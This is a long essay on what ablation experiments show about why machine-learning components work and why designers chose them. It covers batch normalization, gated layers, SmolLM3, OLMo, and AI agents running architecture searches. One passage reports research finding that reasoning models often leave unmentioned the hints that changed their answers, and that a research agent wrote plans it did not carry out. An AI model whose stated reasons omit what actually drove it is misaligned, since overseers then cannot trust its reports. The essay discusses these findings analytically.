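The noise might change the normalised values −1.22, 0 and 1.22 to −1.07, 0.40 and 1.87 at one step and to −1.59, −0.30 and 0.99 at the next. If batch normalization helped by keeping inputs steady, this noise should have cancelled the benefit. The noisy network's inputs were less stable than those of the network without batch normalization, yet it trained much better than that network and almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization.

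The noise may have done so little harm because the next normalising layer subtracts the mean again and so removes part of the added shift, since the same noise stopped the network without batch normalization from training at all. This could defend the original explanation, but the weights between two normalising layers still received the shifting inputs, which according to Ioffe and Szegedy should have made those weights harder to train.

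Santurkar and colleagues also tried a broader definition of the shift, based on how much an update to the earlier layers changes what a layer should do next:

shift = ‖*G* − *G*′‖

Here *G* is the gradient for one layer's weights, and *G*′ is the gradient for the same weights on the same batch after all the earlier layers have made their updates. If those updates don't affect this layer, the two are equal. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had as much shift as those without it, or more. The contrast was greatest in a 25-layer network with no activation functions, which had almost no shift throughout training when it was trained without batch normalization. Adding batch normalization made *G* and *G*′ almost unrelated, yet the network trained far better.

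The noise experiment tests the mechanism because it changes the supposed cause and leaves the layer in place, whereas removing the layer changes everything the layer does. Fortunately, the network trained well. If it had trained badly, the result would have been ambiguous, because the noise might have done harm in a way unrelated to the shift in ordinary training.

### A smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed another explanation, that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the network's weights change. Where the slope of the loss changes abruptly, a long training step overshoots, so steps have to be short. They argue that the added smoothness allows longer steps and faster training.

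Researchers measured the smoothness of the loss by pausing at each training step, moving various distances along the gradient, and recording how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient was almost 100 times more predictable with batch normalization.

They also proved a bound on the gradient. For one unit and a batch of *m* examples,

‖∇*L̂*‖² ≤ (*γ*²/*σ*²) [ ‖∇*L*‖² − (1/*m*)(**1** · ∇*L*)² − (1/*m*)(*ŷ* · ∇*L*)² ]

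where *L* is the loss without the layer and *L̂* is the loss with it. The gradients are with respect to the unit's outputs, *ŷ* is the list of those outputs after normalising, and **1** is a list of *m* ones. The first subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would shift all the outputs equally, and the second is the part that would stretch them about their mean. Normalising undoes both kinds of change, so neither can affect the loss any more.

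The factor in front can cancel this advantage if *γ* is larger than *σ*. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) therefore says that the layer can reduce the gradient considerably "in certain situations", for instance when *γ* is smaller than *σ* or the batch is not too large. The proof also covers only one added layer at one moment, with *γ* and *β* held fixed. The proof makes the smoothing plausible, but the measurements are better evidence that it happens in a real network.

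Santurkar and colleagues then replaced the standard deviation in batch normalization with other measures of size, such as the average or largest absolute value. These substitutes made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalization, but they smoothed the loss surface about as much as batch normalization did, and the networks trained about as well.

| Network | Inputs to the layers | Loss surface | Training |
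|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | fairly stable | rough | slow |
| Batch normalization | fairly stable | smooth | fast |
| Batch normalization plus noise | unstable | no measurement | almost as fast |
| Other normalizations | unstable | smooth | about as fast |

Training speed follows the smoothness of the loss surface wherever smoothness was measured, but not the stability of the inputs. However, the substitutes share more than smoothness with batch normalization, since they also make a layer's output independent of the overall size of its weights.

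*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018), which appeared the same month, bases a rival explanation on that property, arguing that normalising lets training adjust the length and direction of the weights separately. It notes that weight normalization, which rescales the weights instead of the signals, speeds up training similarly. Both explanations may be true. To separate them, researchers would need a network with one property but not the other, such as a batch-normalised network whose loss surface they had deliberately made rough again. Santurkar and colleagues did not run that experiment, so their case against internal covariate shift is stronger than their case for smoothness.

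The answer may also differ between kinds of network. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) summarises an account for residual networks, whose signals can skip over blocks of layers. On this account, batch normalization gives most blocks little influence early in training, so the network at first behaves like a shallower one, which makes the surface smoother. Santurkar and colleagues left residual networks out of their study because these networks already seem to have some of the same benefits, which would have confounded the comparison.

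### Explanation and speculation

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, use internal covariate shift as an example of speculation presented as explanation. They don't object to speculation, which lets researchers share hunches they can't yet test, as long as readers can tell it is speculation. They praise the paper that introduced dropout for keeping its comparison of the method to sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation".

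Ioffe and Szegedy stated as fact that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs during training, but they never specified how to measure it. Later papers repeated their explanation as well known. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) adds that such a vague idea is hard to prove false. Santurkar and colleagues had to test two definitions of the shift, and a defender of the explanation could still propose a third.

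Lipton and Steinhardt want researchers to run more ablations, because when a paper proposes several changes at once, one of them may account for the whole gain. Still, they call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". Researchers can also learn how a method works by looking at the kinds of mistakes it makes, or by checking whether its results hold when the settings or data change.

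### A gain without an explanation

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, reported a gain and left the cause open. He studied the feedforward layers of a Transformer, which process each word separately. A plain layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix, applies an activation function *f*, and multiplies the result by another matrix. A gated layer multiplies the input by two matrices, applies *f* to one of the results, and multiplies the two results together, number by number:

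plain: *f*(*xW*) *W*₂

gated: ( *f*(*xW*) ⊗ *xV* ) *W*₂

Because the gated layer has an extra matrix, Shazeer made it a third narrower, which kept the number of parameters and the computation the same. He then trained one full-length model of each design and measured its loss on held-out text.

| Activation function *f* | Loss with plain layer | Loss with gated layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
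| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| Sigmoid | – | 1.663 |
| None | – | 1.648 |

Gating lowered the loss for all three functions that Shazeer tried with and without it. He also trained four shorter runs of each design, and there the gains from gating were at least four times the largest standard deviation between runs. So gating does improve this model, and the improvement is not due to extra parameters. Shazeer gave no explanation for it, and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." By Lipton and Steinhardt's standard, this is better than a confident guess, which readers could mistake for a finding.

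His results do rule out the most obvious explanation, that gating helps because one signal controls how much of the other passes, from none to all. The sigmoid function fits that description best, since its output lies between 0 and 1, but it gave the highest loss of the five gated versions. With no activation function at all, the gated layer achieved about two-thirds of the best improvement over the ReLU baseline. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from multiplying two signals together.

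Six years later, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, still described the reasons as unclear and proposed one. A network learns some patterns in its data faster than others, and in their theory the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates is the condition number *κ*. After *t* training steps, the loss is at most

(1 − 1/*κ*)^*t* × starting loss

This formula guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the loss after 459 steps if *κ* is 100, and after 44 steps if *κ* is 10. For a two-layer network trained on *n* examples of *d* numbers each, Lyu and colleagues derive a condition number that grows as *n*/*d* with plain layers and as *n*/*d*² with gated ones. A gated network should therefore learn faster.

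The derivation assumes random inputs and a very wide network whose weights hardly change during training, which is far from how a large language model trains. Lyu and colleagues also compared gated and plain versions of larger models, including GPT-2. At the same training loss, both versions did about equally well on new data, which suggests that gating helps a model fit its training data rather than generalise from it. This result is consistent with their theory, but also with any other explanation in which gating speeds up training.

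Shazeer's results weakly support this too. The advantage of SwiGLU, the gated layer with Swish, over the ReLU baseline shrank from 0.053 after 65,536 steps to 0.041 after eight times as many steps. If gating only helped the model learn faster, the advantage should keep shrinking with longer training. A more direct test would be to improve a plain network's condition number by some other means and check whether gating still helped.

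### One transistor at a time

Nobody knows the true mechanism in these cases, so it is hard to judge how much an experimenter could learn about it from removal alone. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the method on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The behaviours they studied were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each game.

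Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games. Some were necessary only for Donkey Kong, so a neuroscientist might have called them "Donkey Kong transistors".

Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors form circuits for simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, which any program can use. Suppose removing a transistor broke the carry from the twos column to the fours column in binary addition. The processor would still get 2 + 1 and 4 + 1 right, but it would calculate 3 + 1 as 0. If only one game needed a sum like 3 + 1 in order to start, only that game would fail, and the circuit would look specific to it.

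If an experimenter could make the processor do one sum at a time, they would find that removing the transistor makes it fail exactly when a sum needs that carry, which comes close to identifying what the transistor is for. Jonas and Kording themselves think removals could have told them more if they had been able to isolate a single function, for example by having the processor repeat one arithmetic operation. They also suggest that researchers who already understood binary numbers well could find an adder by controlling the inputs and outputs of a small region.

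The choice of test was part of the problem, because starting a game uses many circuits at once and either succeeds or fails. Newell warned about this situation in 1974. The same removals would have been more informative with a narrower task and a graded score, although the experimenter would still have needed the concept of addition to interpret the results.

### Tests that go beyond removal

Researchers can test a proposed mechanism by looking for a dose-response relationship, which means changing the supposed cause in steps and checking whether the score changes with it. The team with the web filter could keep the short pages out and put false statements back a few at a time, while keeping the total amount of text fixed. The score should change as the false statements return if they were the cause, and stay about the same if the short pages were.

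| Share of false statements put back | Accuracy if false statements do the harm | Accuracy if short pages do the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 50% | about 44.5% | 46.0% |
| 100% | 43.0% | 46.0% |

The real decline might not be linear, but any clear decline would count against the explanation based on short pages. Santurkar and colleagues tested only one strength of noise. Testing several increasing strengths would have shown whether unstable inputs matter a little or not at all.

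Ablating a component in steps helps explain why it works only if the steps vary the supposed cause. Hütten and colleagues disabled 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% of the weights in each part of DETR, an object detector, with 100 random selections at each level. As they disabled more of the attention that brings image information into the decoder, the fit of the boxes fell steadily, by 26 points at 50%. The model's ability to name the objects held up until the 50% level, so this part seems to matter more for placing boxes than for naming what is in them. But the experiment varied how much of the component was working, not any particular thing it does, so the steady decline is consistent with almost as many mechanisms as the result of a single removal would be.

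Another test is to replace the component with something that shares only the supposed cause. The web filter, for example, could be replaced with one that deletes false statements but keeps short pages. If the gain is the same, removing false statements is enough to produce it. Sun and colleagues did something similar with PPO, replacing the clipping with another limit on how far the policy moves. It is hard to find a substitute that shares nothing else with the original. The alternative normalizations ruled out stable inputs as the reason for fast training, but they were too similar to batch normalization to show that smoothness was the reason.

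Researchers can also use the explanation to predict an experiment's result before they run it. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work. On a reliable encyclopedia with many short entries, the web filter should still help if it works by removing short pages, but not if it works by removing false statements. The smoothness account correctly implies that batch normalization allows higher learning rates, but Ioffe and Szegedy had already reported that in 2015, so it was not a prediction.

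A prediction has to be able to fail. Hütten and colleagues based their predictions on the papers that introduced each model. When DETR's decoder self-attention mattered far less than they had predicted, they suggested that other connections already supply the information it provides. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result, so it needs its own test.

Deformable DETR is a later version of DETR that looks at only a few points in the image. The researchers gave one reason to expect it to be more sensitive to damage and one to expect it to be less sensitive, and said they could not tell which effect would be larger. Damage to the encoder's attention did about half as much harm as in DETR. This is only weak support for either reason, because they could have explained the opposite result too.

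They made a clearer prediction about the object queries, the learned values from which the decoder starts its search for objects. Deformable DETR has more of these queries than DETR, and they expected it to be more sensitive to losing them. Disabling 5% of them lowered its score by about 6 points. But when they disabled half, its score fell about as much as DETR's, so the prediction held only when few queries were disabled.

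## Does an ablation show why the designers chose it?

Even a correct explanation of how a component works does not show why the designers chose it. In the invented web filter example, the team may have installed the filter only because its previous model had one.

Designers often have reasons other than a measured gain. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trained a small language model called SmolLM3, gives many examples. Qwen's developers based their first models on the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2's developers started from DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face recommends starting from an established design because other people have already found its faults. Other choices depend on how much memory the chips have, what the training software supports or how much time is left.

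### Three conditions

An ablation is evidence of the design rationale to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. The team ran it before making the decision.
2. A different result would have changed the decision.
3. The team could really have chosen one of the alternatives.

Suppose the filter team runs its ablation before training the full model, but also needs the filter to cut the data down to what it can process within its budget. The team would have kept the filter even if accuracy had fallen by a point, so the second condition fails despite the timing. It also fails if the team's filter beats a rival whose licence forbids commercial use, because the team would have had to use its own filter anyway.

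When the third condition fails, the second fails too, because no result can change a decision that has only one option. The third is still worth checking separately because anyone can look up evidence about budgets, licences and software features, while it is hard to establish from outside whether a result would have changed someone's mind.

An ablation can be part of the rationale for a component even if the component doesn't raise the score. A team may want a component because it saves memory, and run the ablation only to check that accuracy doesn't fall. A bad result would have stopped the change, so the ablation contributed to the decision, but a reader who sees only the accuracy table won't learn that the main reason was memory.

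### How much a published table adds

A reader who finds a favourable ablation in a paper can estimate how far it should change their mind about the rationale. Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the choice rested on an ablation) / P(evidence if the team inherited the choice)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds on whether the team chose a component because of an ablation or inherited it. Suppose also that the team would publish a favourable ablation table with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. The second figure is high because a component that survived in earlier models probably does help, and papers are expected to have such tables. Seeing a favourable table then raises the odds that the choice rested on an ablation to 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29 to 1, a probability of 56%.

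Suppose the reader finds a dated record from before the decision, such as a note that lists the options, the test and the result that would settle it. Suppose also that such a record would exist with probability 0.9 if the choice rested on the ablation, and 0.1 if the team inherited the component. The odds that the choice rested on the ablation then rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. All of these probabilities are invented. The last column shows the results for a reader who starts out thinking that only one choice in five rests on an ablation.

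| Evidence | If the choice rested on an ablation | If the team inherited it | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable table in the paper | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% | 24% |
| No favourable table | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 8% |
| Dated record from before the decision | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 69% |

With these numbers, a reader learns more from a missing table than from a published one. But developers leave out tables for other reasons, including secrecy. Hugging Face points out that the reports on DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3 contain no ablations of their new learning-rate schedules. DeepSeek may have run some and kept them private.

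The size of an ablation's effect tells us little about whether the designers chose the component because of the ablation. The filter's gain of 14 standard deviations is excellent evidence that the filter helps, but an inherited filter could produce the same gain. A large effect makes it more likely that the ablation was the reason only if inherited components tend to have smaller effects.

### Reasons written afterwards

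A post hoc rationale, one that people give after making the choice, need not be dishonest. The social psychologist Norbert Kerr described one common form in *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A researcher sees a result, thinks of a hypothesis that fits it, and writes the paper as though the hypothesis had come first. The filter team might try eight filters, find that the best one happens to drop short pages, and open its paper with an argument that short pages teach a model little. The numbers would be correct, but readers would think the team had tested the argument with an experiment that could have refuted it. Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint about speculation presented as explanation applies here too.

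Some ablations are also run after the design was chosen, because peer reviewers asked for them. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) collected about 89,100 reviews of some 22,800 papers submitted between 2023 and 2025 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Nearly half of the papers had at least one review that mentioned ablations. A language model searched those reviews and found concrete requests for ablations for 5,960 papers, about 26% of the total. In a random sample of 50 of these papers, 41 had the suggested ablations added, either in the reply to reviewers or in a later version.

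If that sample is typical, researchers added an ablation to about a fifth of all submissions because a reviewer asked for one. Such an ablation fails the first condition because the design was already finished, though it can still show that the component helps. A reader of the final paper may be unable to tell it from an ablation that guided the design. Abramovich and Chechik wanted to know whether reviewers' suggestions were useful, so their count doesn't show how often the added results were favourable, or whether any researchers changed their design in response.

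Unfavourable ablations are harder to count because teams can leave them out. According to Hugging Face, published reports "only show what worked". Its own team ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3. These used 115,200 GPU hours, about 42% as many as the main training run. A results table with ten rows would have shown little of what the team tried.

Preregistration is meant to prevent both problems. Researchers write down their hypothesis, experiment and analysis before they see any results, and in a registered report, a journal accepts the paper based on that plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of 152 standard psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which would explain some of the gap, but it is large enough to suggest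 that many negative results normally go unreported.

Machine-learning researchers tried the format at a 2020 NeurIPS workshop, where reviewers judged proposals before the authors ran the experiments. A workshop of volunteers can show that the format is practical, but measuring how much it changes published ablations would require comparing similar projects with and without it.

For design rationales, a team could get the useful part of preregistration with little effort by writing a dated note before running the ablation, such as "We will keep the filter if it adds at least one point over three seeds." The note would establish that the rule came before the result and give good evidence about which result would have changed the decision, but it would not show that the team had a real alternative.

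### Sorting SmolLM3's decisions

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. The team started from the architecture of the model's predecessor, SmolLM2, and a layout borrowed from Qwen2.5-3B. Its rule was to make a change only after testing showed that the change helped, or that it brought some other benefit without doing harm. The table sorts eight of the decisions.

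| Decision | Result of the team's test | What settled it | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% code in the first stage of training | 25% code lowered English scores | the test, and the wish for a model that can program | ablated |
| Attention heads share stored vectors | as accurate as without sharing | less memory in use | ablated |
| Learning rate of 0.0002 | 0.0001 much slower, 0.0003 slightly better | lower risk of unstable training | ablated |
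| One table of word vectors for both input and output | matched a larger model with two tables | the test, but SmolLM2 already had it | inherited and ablated |
| Two web datasets in equal parts | 50/50 and 60/40 were best | the test, which agreed with SmolLM2's | inherited and ablated |
| Every parameter active for every token | none | phone memory, a three-month schedule, existing software | constrained |
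| 11 trillion training tokens | none | 384 chips for about a month | constrained |
| No penalty on very large outputs | the penalty made no difference | it slowed training, and the team had not optimised it in time | constrained |

The share of code meets the conditions best. The team had read that training on 25% code improves a model's general abilities, so it began with that share. Scores on English tests fell, and the team reduced the share to 10%. The result changed the decision, and other shares were available. But the ablation explains only why the share isn't 25%. English scores were no better with 10% code than with none, and the team kept the code because it wanted the model to write programs.

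Several of the other ablations were also checks for harm. While a language model writes, it stores vectors for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. Each attention head, a unit that runs its own attention calculation, normally stores its own set. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this would take 4 GB for a text of 8,192 tokens. If every four heads share one set, it takes 1 GB. The team tested different amounts of sharing in a smaller model with 32 heads. Moderate sharing did about as well as none, but accuracy fell when all the heads shared one or two sets. These failures help explain the design choice because they show what kind of result would have ruled an option out. The team shared sets to save memory and used the ablation to find how much sharing was acceptable.

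The team chose a learning rate of 0.0002, even though 0.0003 scored slightly better in the short tests, because they thought the higher rate was more likely to make a month-long run unstable. Someone who had only the scores would probably guess that they chose 0.0003.

The team sometimes relied on other people's ablations. It left out QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that attention compares, because another group had found that it hurts performance on long texts. Zhao and colleagues' favourable results for QK-Norm came from short tests, so they have little bearing on a model designed for long documents. Multi-head latent attention, an alternative that compresses the stored vectors, was not an option because the team's training software didn't support it when the ablations were run.

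The real reason for a design choice can rest on doubtful evidence, as the choice of optimizer shows. The team compared AdamW with two newer optimizers, Muon and AdEMAMix, in a 1-billion-parameter model. Both newer ones reached a lower loss, but at 3 billion parameters training with them broke down more often, so the team chose AdamW. It later found a bug in the software that splits a model across chips, and it suspects, but hasn't confirmed, that the bug contributed to the breakdowns. If it did, the breakdowns would still be why the team chose AdamW, but they would no longer be good evidence that AdamW is the better optimizer for this model.

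All of this comes from a guide written after the model was finished, so it is weaker evidence than a dated record. Some of its ablations may also have been run after the decisions were made. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the post that announced the model, describes a test of shared vectors in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The guide's detailed charts mostly come from a model with about 1 billion parameters, and it presents at least one of these experiments, a sweep over four learning rates, as an illustration. The 3-billion-parameter runs are better evidence of why the designers made their choices.

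However, the team admits to choices that it would probably have left out or justified in a tidied account. It added Wikipedia and several other sources to the data for variety, although they had no effect on performance. It also describes in detail how its ablations missed a serious fault.

### The fault that every ablation shared

SmolLM3's full run had problems that the short runs had not revealed. Within hours, the training speed fell sharply. The 24-terabyte dataset had overfilled the shared storage, which began removing files that the run still needed. After the team moved the data, the speed kept dropping because the program that fed text to the model built an index that grew with the planned number of steps. The drops were much smaller in a 32,000-step run than in the full run of 3.2 million steps.

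The more serious fault was in the model itself. After about 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 scored worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point, despite having almost twice as many parameters and better data. The team had tested the changes to the architecture and the data, so it suspected one of the few remaining differences, which was that the software split SmolLM3's weight matrices between two chips because the model was too large for one. Both chips used the same random seed, so the two halves of the weights started out correlated instead of independent.

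To confirm this, the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the split. The split version had a higher loss and lower test scores. The team corrected the seeds and restarted the full run from the beginning. The restart and debugging took 46,080 GPU hours, about a sixth as many as the main run.

The 3-billion-parameter ablations had used the same faulty software, and their results had looked reasonable. If a fault lowers every score by the same amount *f*, a leave-one-out ablation cannot detect it:

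effect of *c* = [*M*(*S*) − *f*] − [*M*(*S* without *c*) − *f*] = *M*(*S*) − *M*(*S* without *c*)

This is reassuring for the ablations, because a fault that hurts both versions equally doesn't change the comparison between them. But if the fault interacts with the component being tested, it affects the two runs differently and the measured effect is wrong. This may have happened with Muon. The team found the fault only by comparing SmolLM3 with a model trained without the fault.

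After the correction, the team checked that SmolLM3's recipe beat SmolLM2's at 3 billion parameters. This supports the new recipe as a whole but doesn't show whether each component would have won its own ablation without the bug.

The ablations did help the team find the bug. Because the team had already tested most of the other changes, few possible causes remained, and it fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores.

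### What the OLMo releases make checkable

The research institute Ai2 went further than a retrospective guide with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), releasing language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters along with the training code, the training logs, and every checkpoint and data point used to build them. With dated logs and code, outsiders can check whether a test came before a decision without relying on the developers' memory. They can also restart training from a checkpoint and try an alternative, although according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), reproducing the larger OLMo models from scratch costs more than most individual research groups can afford.

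Sorting the decisions behind these models still takes some inference. For OLMo 2, the previous generation, Ai2 exempted the word vectors from weight decay, the gradual shrinking of a model's weights, because a test showed that this made training more stable. When Hugging Face tested the same exemption for SmolLM3, it saw almost no difference in loss or scores, but adopted it anyway. Hugging Face seems to have based the choice on Ai2's result rather than its own.

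OLMo 2's warm-up length was probably inherited. The 7-billion-parameter version raises its learning rate over 2,000 steps, as do SmolLM3 and four DeepSeek models, the largest of which has 671 billion parameters. If each team had tuned this setting for its own model, they probably wouldn't all have chosen the same round number.

Openness itself limits which training data designers can choose. Ai2 releases all of Olmo 3's training data, so text it had no right to share was presumably never an option, however well that text might have done in an ablation.

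The settings alone can't explain other decisions. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model gives every attention head its own stored vectors, while most recent models share or compress them. Ai2 might have tested sharing and rejected it, kept the older design out of habit, or had no time to change it, and the finished model would look the same in each case. Logs can show that a test came too late to influence the decision, but they show what the team would have done with a different result only if someone wrote that down beforehand, as some AI agents do before each run.

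## What evidence comes with designs proposed by AI systems?

When an AI agent designs a model, the people who set it up can make it record its plan and reason before every run. By contrast, Hugging Face's team explained much of SmolLM3's design only after the model was finished. Two projects from 2026 had agents both do the design work and keep the records, so outsiders can check when the agents made each decision as well as how each design scored.

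### About a hundred changes, one at a time

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one language-model agent work on an image classifier for about ten weeks. The classifier used attention only between channels (the separate maps of features, such as edges or textures, that a network computes across a picture), whereas an ordinary vision Transformer uses attention between patches of the picture. Most published recipes are for ordinary vision Transformers, so the agent could not simply copy one.

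For each experiment the agent followed the same steps:

1. It read its log of earlier experiments.
2. It proposed one change and logged the motivation, the exact change and the expected cost.
3. It submitted a training run and stopped until the run had finished.
4. It added the result to the log.
5. It kept the change if accuracy beat the best version so far, and otherwise undid it.

The agent began with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It then moved to a larger model on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and finally to ImageNet, which has a thousand. The published list of experiments contains 111 changes, and the agent kept 35 of them.

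For those 35 changes, the procedure nearly meets all three conditions for a design rationale. The run came before the decision, a lower score would have reversed the decision, and undoing the change was always possible. So a reader knows that each change is in the model because one run scored higher with it.

The agent did not apply the rule consistently. It discarded one change that gained 0.01 points and kept others that gained the same amount. On CIFAR-100, it discarded a change to the model's depth and width that scored 84.11%, 2.77 points above the baseline, and finally settled on a version that scored 83.37%. The discarded run may have trained for longer than the others, which would make the comparison unfair, but the list has no column for training length.

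A bigger problem is that the agent never repeated a run with a different seed, though its instructions suggested it. Safdar and Saadeldin did not budget for repeating every accepted change either, so nobody knows how much the scores vary by chance. Of the 35 gains, 23 were below 0.2 points, and four were 0.01 points, which is one image on a standard CIFAR test set of 10,000.

An agent that keeps every change that raises the score will also keep some that raised it only by chance. The next change then has to beat that inflated score, so the agent may reject changes that help a little.

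A few of the agent's conclusions have better support because it tested the same idea twice, in different versions of the model. Splitting the attention into several heads lowered performance by 1.13 points early in the search and by 0.36 points later. Making the first stage of the network deeper lowered it by 0.56 points and then by 0.31. A drop in two versions is less likely to be due to chance than a drop in one, though these repeats don't replace extra seeds.

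### A gain of 21 points and a loss of one

The agent's first change was to add feedforward layers, which process each channel separately after attention has mixed them. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.67% to 91.08%. Safdar and Saadeldin credit the change with 79.5% of all the progress on that dataset.

The agent's 39th experiment, H39, is described as a test of removing the feedforward layers. By then the agent had kept 14 more changes. Accuracy fell by only 1.07 points, from 95.10% to 94.03%.

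If H39 removed the layers and changed nothing else, the layers had an add-one-in effect of 21.41 points and a leave-one-out effect of 1.07, so their interaction with the 14 later changes was −20.34 points. The later changes would have made most of the layers' contribution redundant. The layers would account for 84% of the gain up to that point if counted first, and 4% if counted last.

But H39 may have replaced the feedforward layers with extra attention layers. The appendix lists it as "Deep pure CA", where CA stands for channel attention. "Pure" fits a model without feedforward layers, and "deep" suggests that the agent added attention layers at the same time. If so, 1.07 points is the advantage of feedforward layers over extra attention layers, and removing the feedforward layers without replacing them might have hurt performance much more. The two numbers therefore aren't enough to conclude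 that the feedforward layers had become nearly redundant.

The agent's second experiment is easier to interpret. The agent removed the feedforward layers from the first two of the model's three stages, and accuracy fell by 1.11 points to 89.97%. The feedforward layers in the last stage alone were therefore enough for 20.30 of the 21.41 points. The agent did not test whether the layers in the first two stages would have done as well on their own.

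Part of the 21.41-point gain may come from having a larger model. Feedforward layers add weights, and the agent, unlike Shazeer, did not keep the parameter count constant. The model grew from 1.72 million parameters to 5.99 million by the end of the first phase. Model size may also explain part of the final result on ImageNet, where the best version had 20% more parameters than the baseline and beat it by 0.26 points in a single run.

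Safdar and Saadeldin report that the agent almost always followed a success with an ablation of the new component, without being told to. The second experiment is a clear example. But in their list of experiments, most of the titles that follow a success describe a further change rather than an ablation. For instance, after an extra training signal in the middle of the network gained 0.60 points, the next experiment made the sharpness of the attention adjustable. The finished design therefore has many parts that the agent tested only once, when it added them to an earlier version of the model.

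### Settings that changed sign

Three training settings that hurt on CIFAR-10 helped on CIFAR-100.

| Setting | What it does | CIFAR-10, 5.8M parameters | CIFAR-100, 22M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | blends pairs of training images | switched off together with CutMix: +0.68 | mild version switched on: +0.77 |
| Label smoothing | treats the correct label as slightly uncertain | switched off: +0.13 | switched on: +0.30 |
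| Drop-path | skips random layers during training | switched off: +0.46 | switched off: −0.60 |

The first Mixup result comes from a run in which the agent also switched off CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, so it doesn't show which of the two was harmful. In a later run the agent brought back only a light version of Mixup and lost 0.27 points, which suggests that Mixup was harmful by itself. The evidence on drop-path is more mixed than the table implies, because the agent later restored small amounts of it on CIFAR-10 and kept them, for gains of 0.04 and 0.03 points.

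Safdar and Saadeldin suggest that Mixup and label smoothing help more with a hundred categories, and that the value of drop-path depends on model size. Both explanations are plausible, but the dataset and the model size changed together, so the experiments can't separate their effects. The training protocol also differed between phases, and Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that this may have caused some of the reversals.

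The agent reused its CIFAR-10 settings on the new dataset and began to retest them only after the researchers told it to. Its log contained a sound reason for switching off drop-path, but that reason applied only to the model and data used in that test.

### Why the agent proposed each change

The log is better evidence of why the agent kept a change than of why it proposed it, because a language model's stated reasons often leave out what influenced it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note giving a supposed answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better. In the 2026 log, near the end of the search, the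 agent repeatedly wrote notes such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" but then proposed another small variation on its existing design. The instructions may also have influenced the agent more than its notes suggest. Safdar and Saadeldin listed five possible directions in the instructions for the ImageNet phase, and the agent tried versions of all five. A log entry could accurately cite a published paper as the basis for one of these proposals and still omit the main reason for it.

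### Sixteen agents and a second memory

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) ran a larger search with sixteen agents, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each began with notes on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or the design of computer caches. Before a run, an agent had to write down what would change, why it should help and which result would count against the idea. Two other agents then reviewed the proposal.

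The agents worked on linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text, usually a matrix, instead of a store of vectors that grows with the text. The summary is updated at every token. The starting design, Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), uses the matrix to predict a vector for each new token, compares the prediction with the actual vector, and corrects the matrix to reduce the error.

The agents made 80 proposals, 63 of which led to a trained and tested model with about 150 million parameters. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a single vector as a second memory alongside the matrix. This vector contributes the same information whatever the model is looking up. Liu and colleagues then trained CFDN and GDN2 at 1.3 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for each.

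The table compares the two designs at both sizes. Perplexity is another way to express validation loss, so lower is better.

| Test | GDN2, 150M | CFDN, 150M | Change | GDN2, 1.3B | CFDN, 1.3B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 34.93 | 33.84 | 3.1% lower | 16.05 | 15.74 | 1.9% lower |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 54.74 | 52.33 | 4.4% lower | 11.22 | 11.04 | 1.6% lower |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60% | 43.29% | −0.31 points | 52.65% | 54.53% | +1.88 points |
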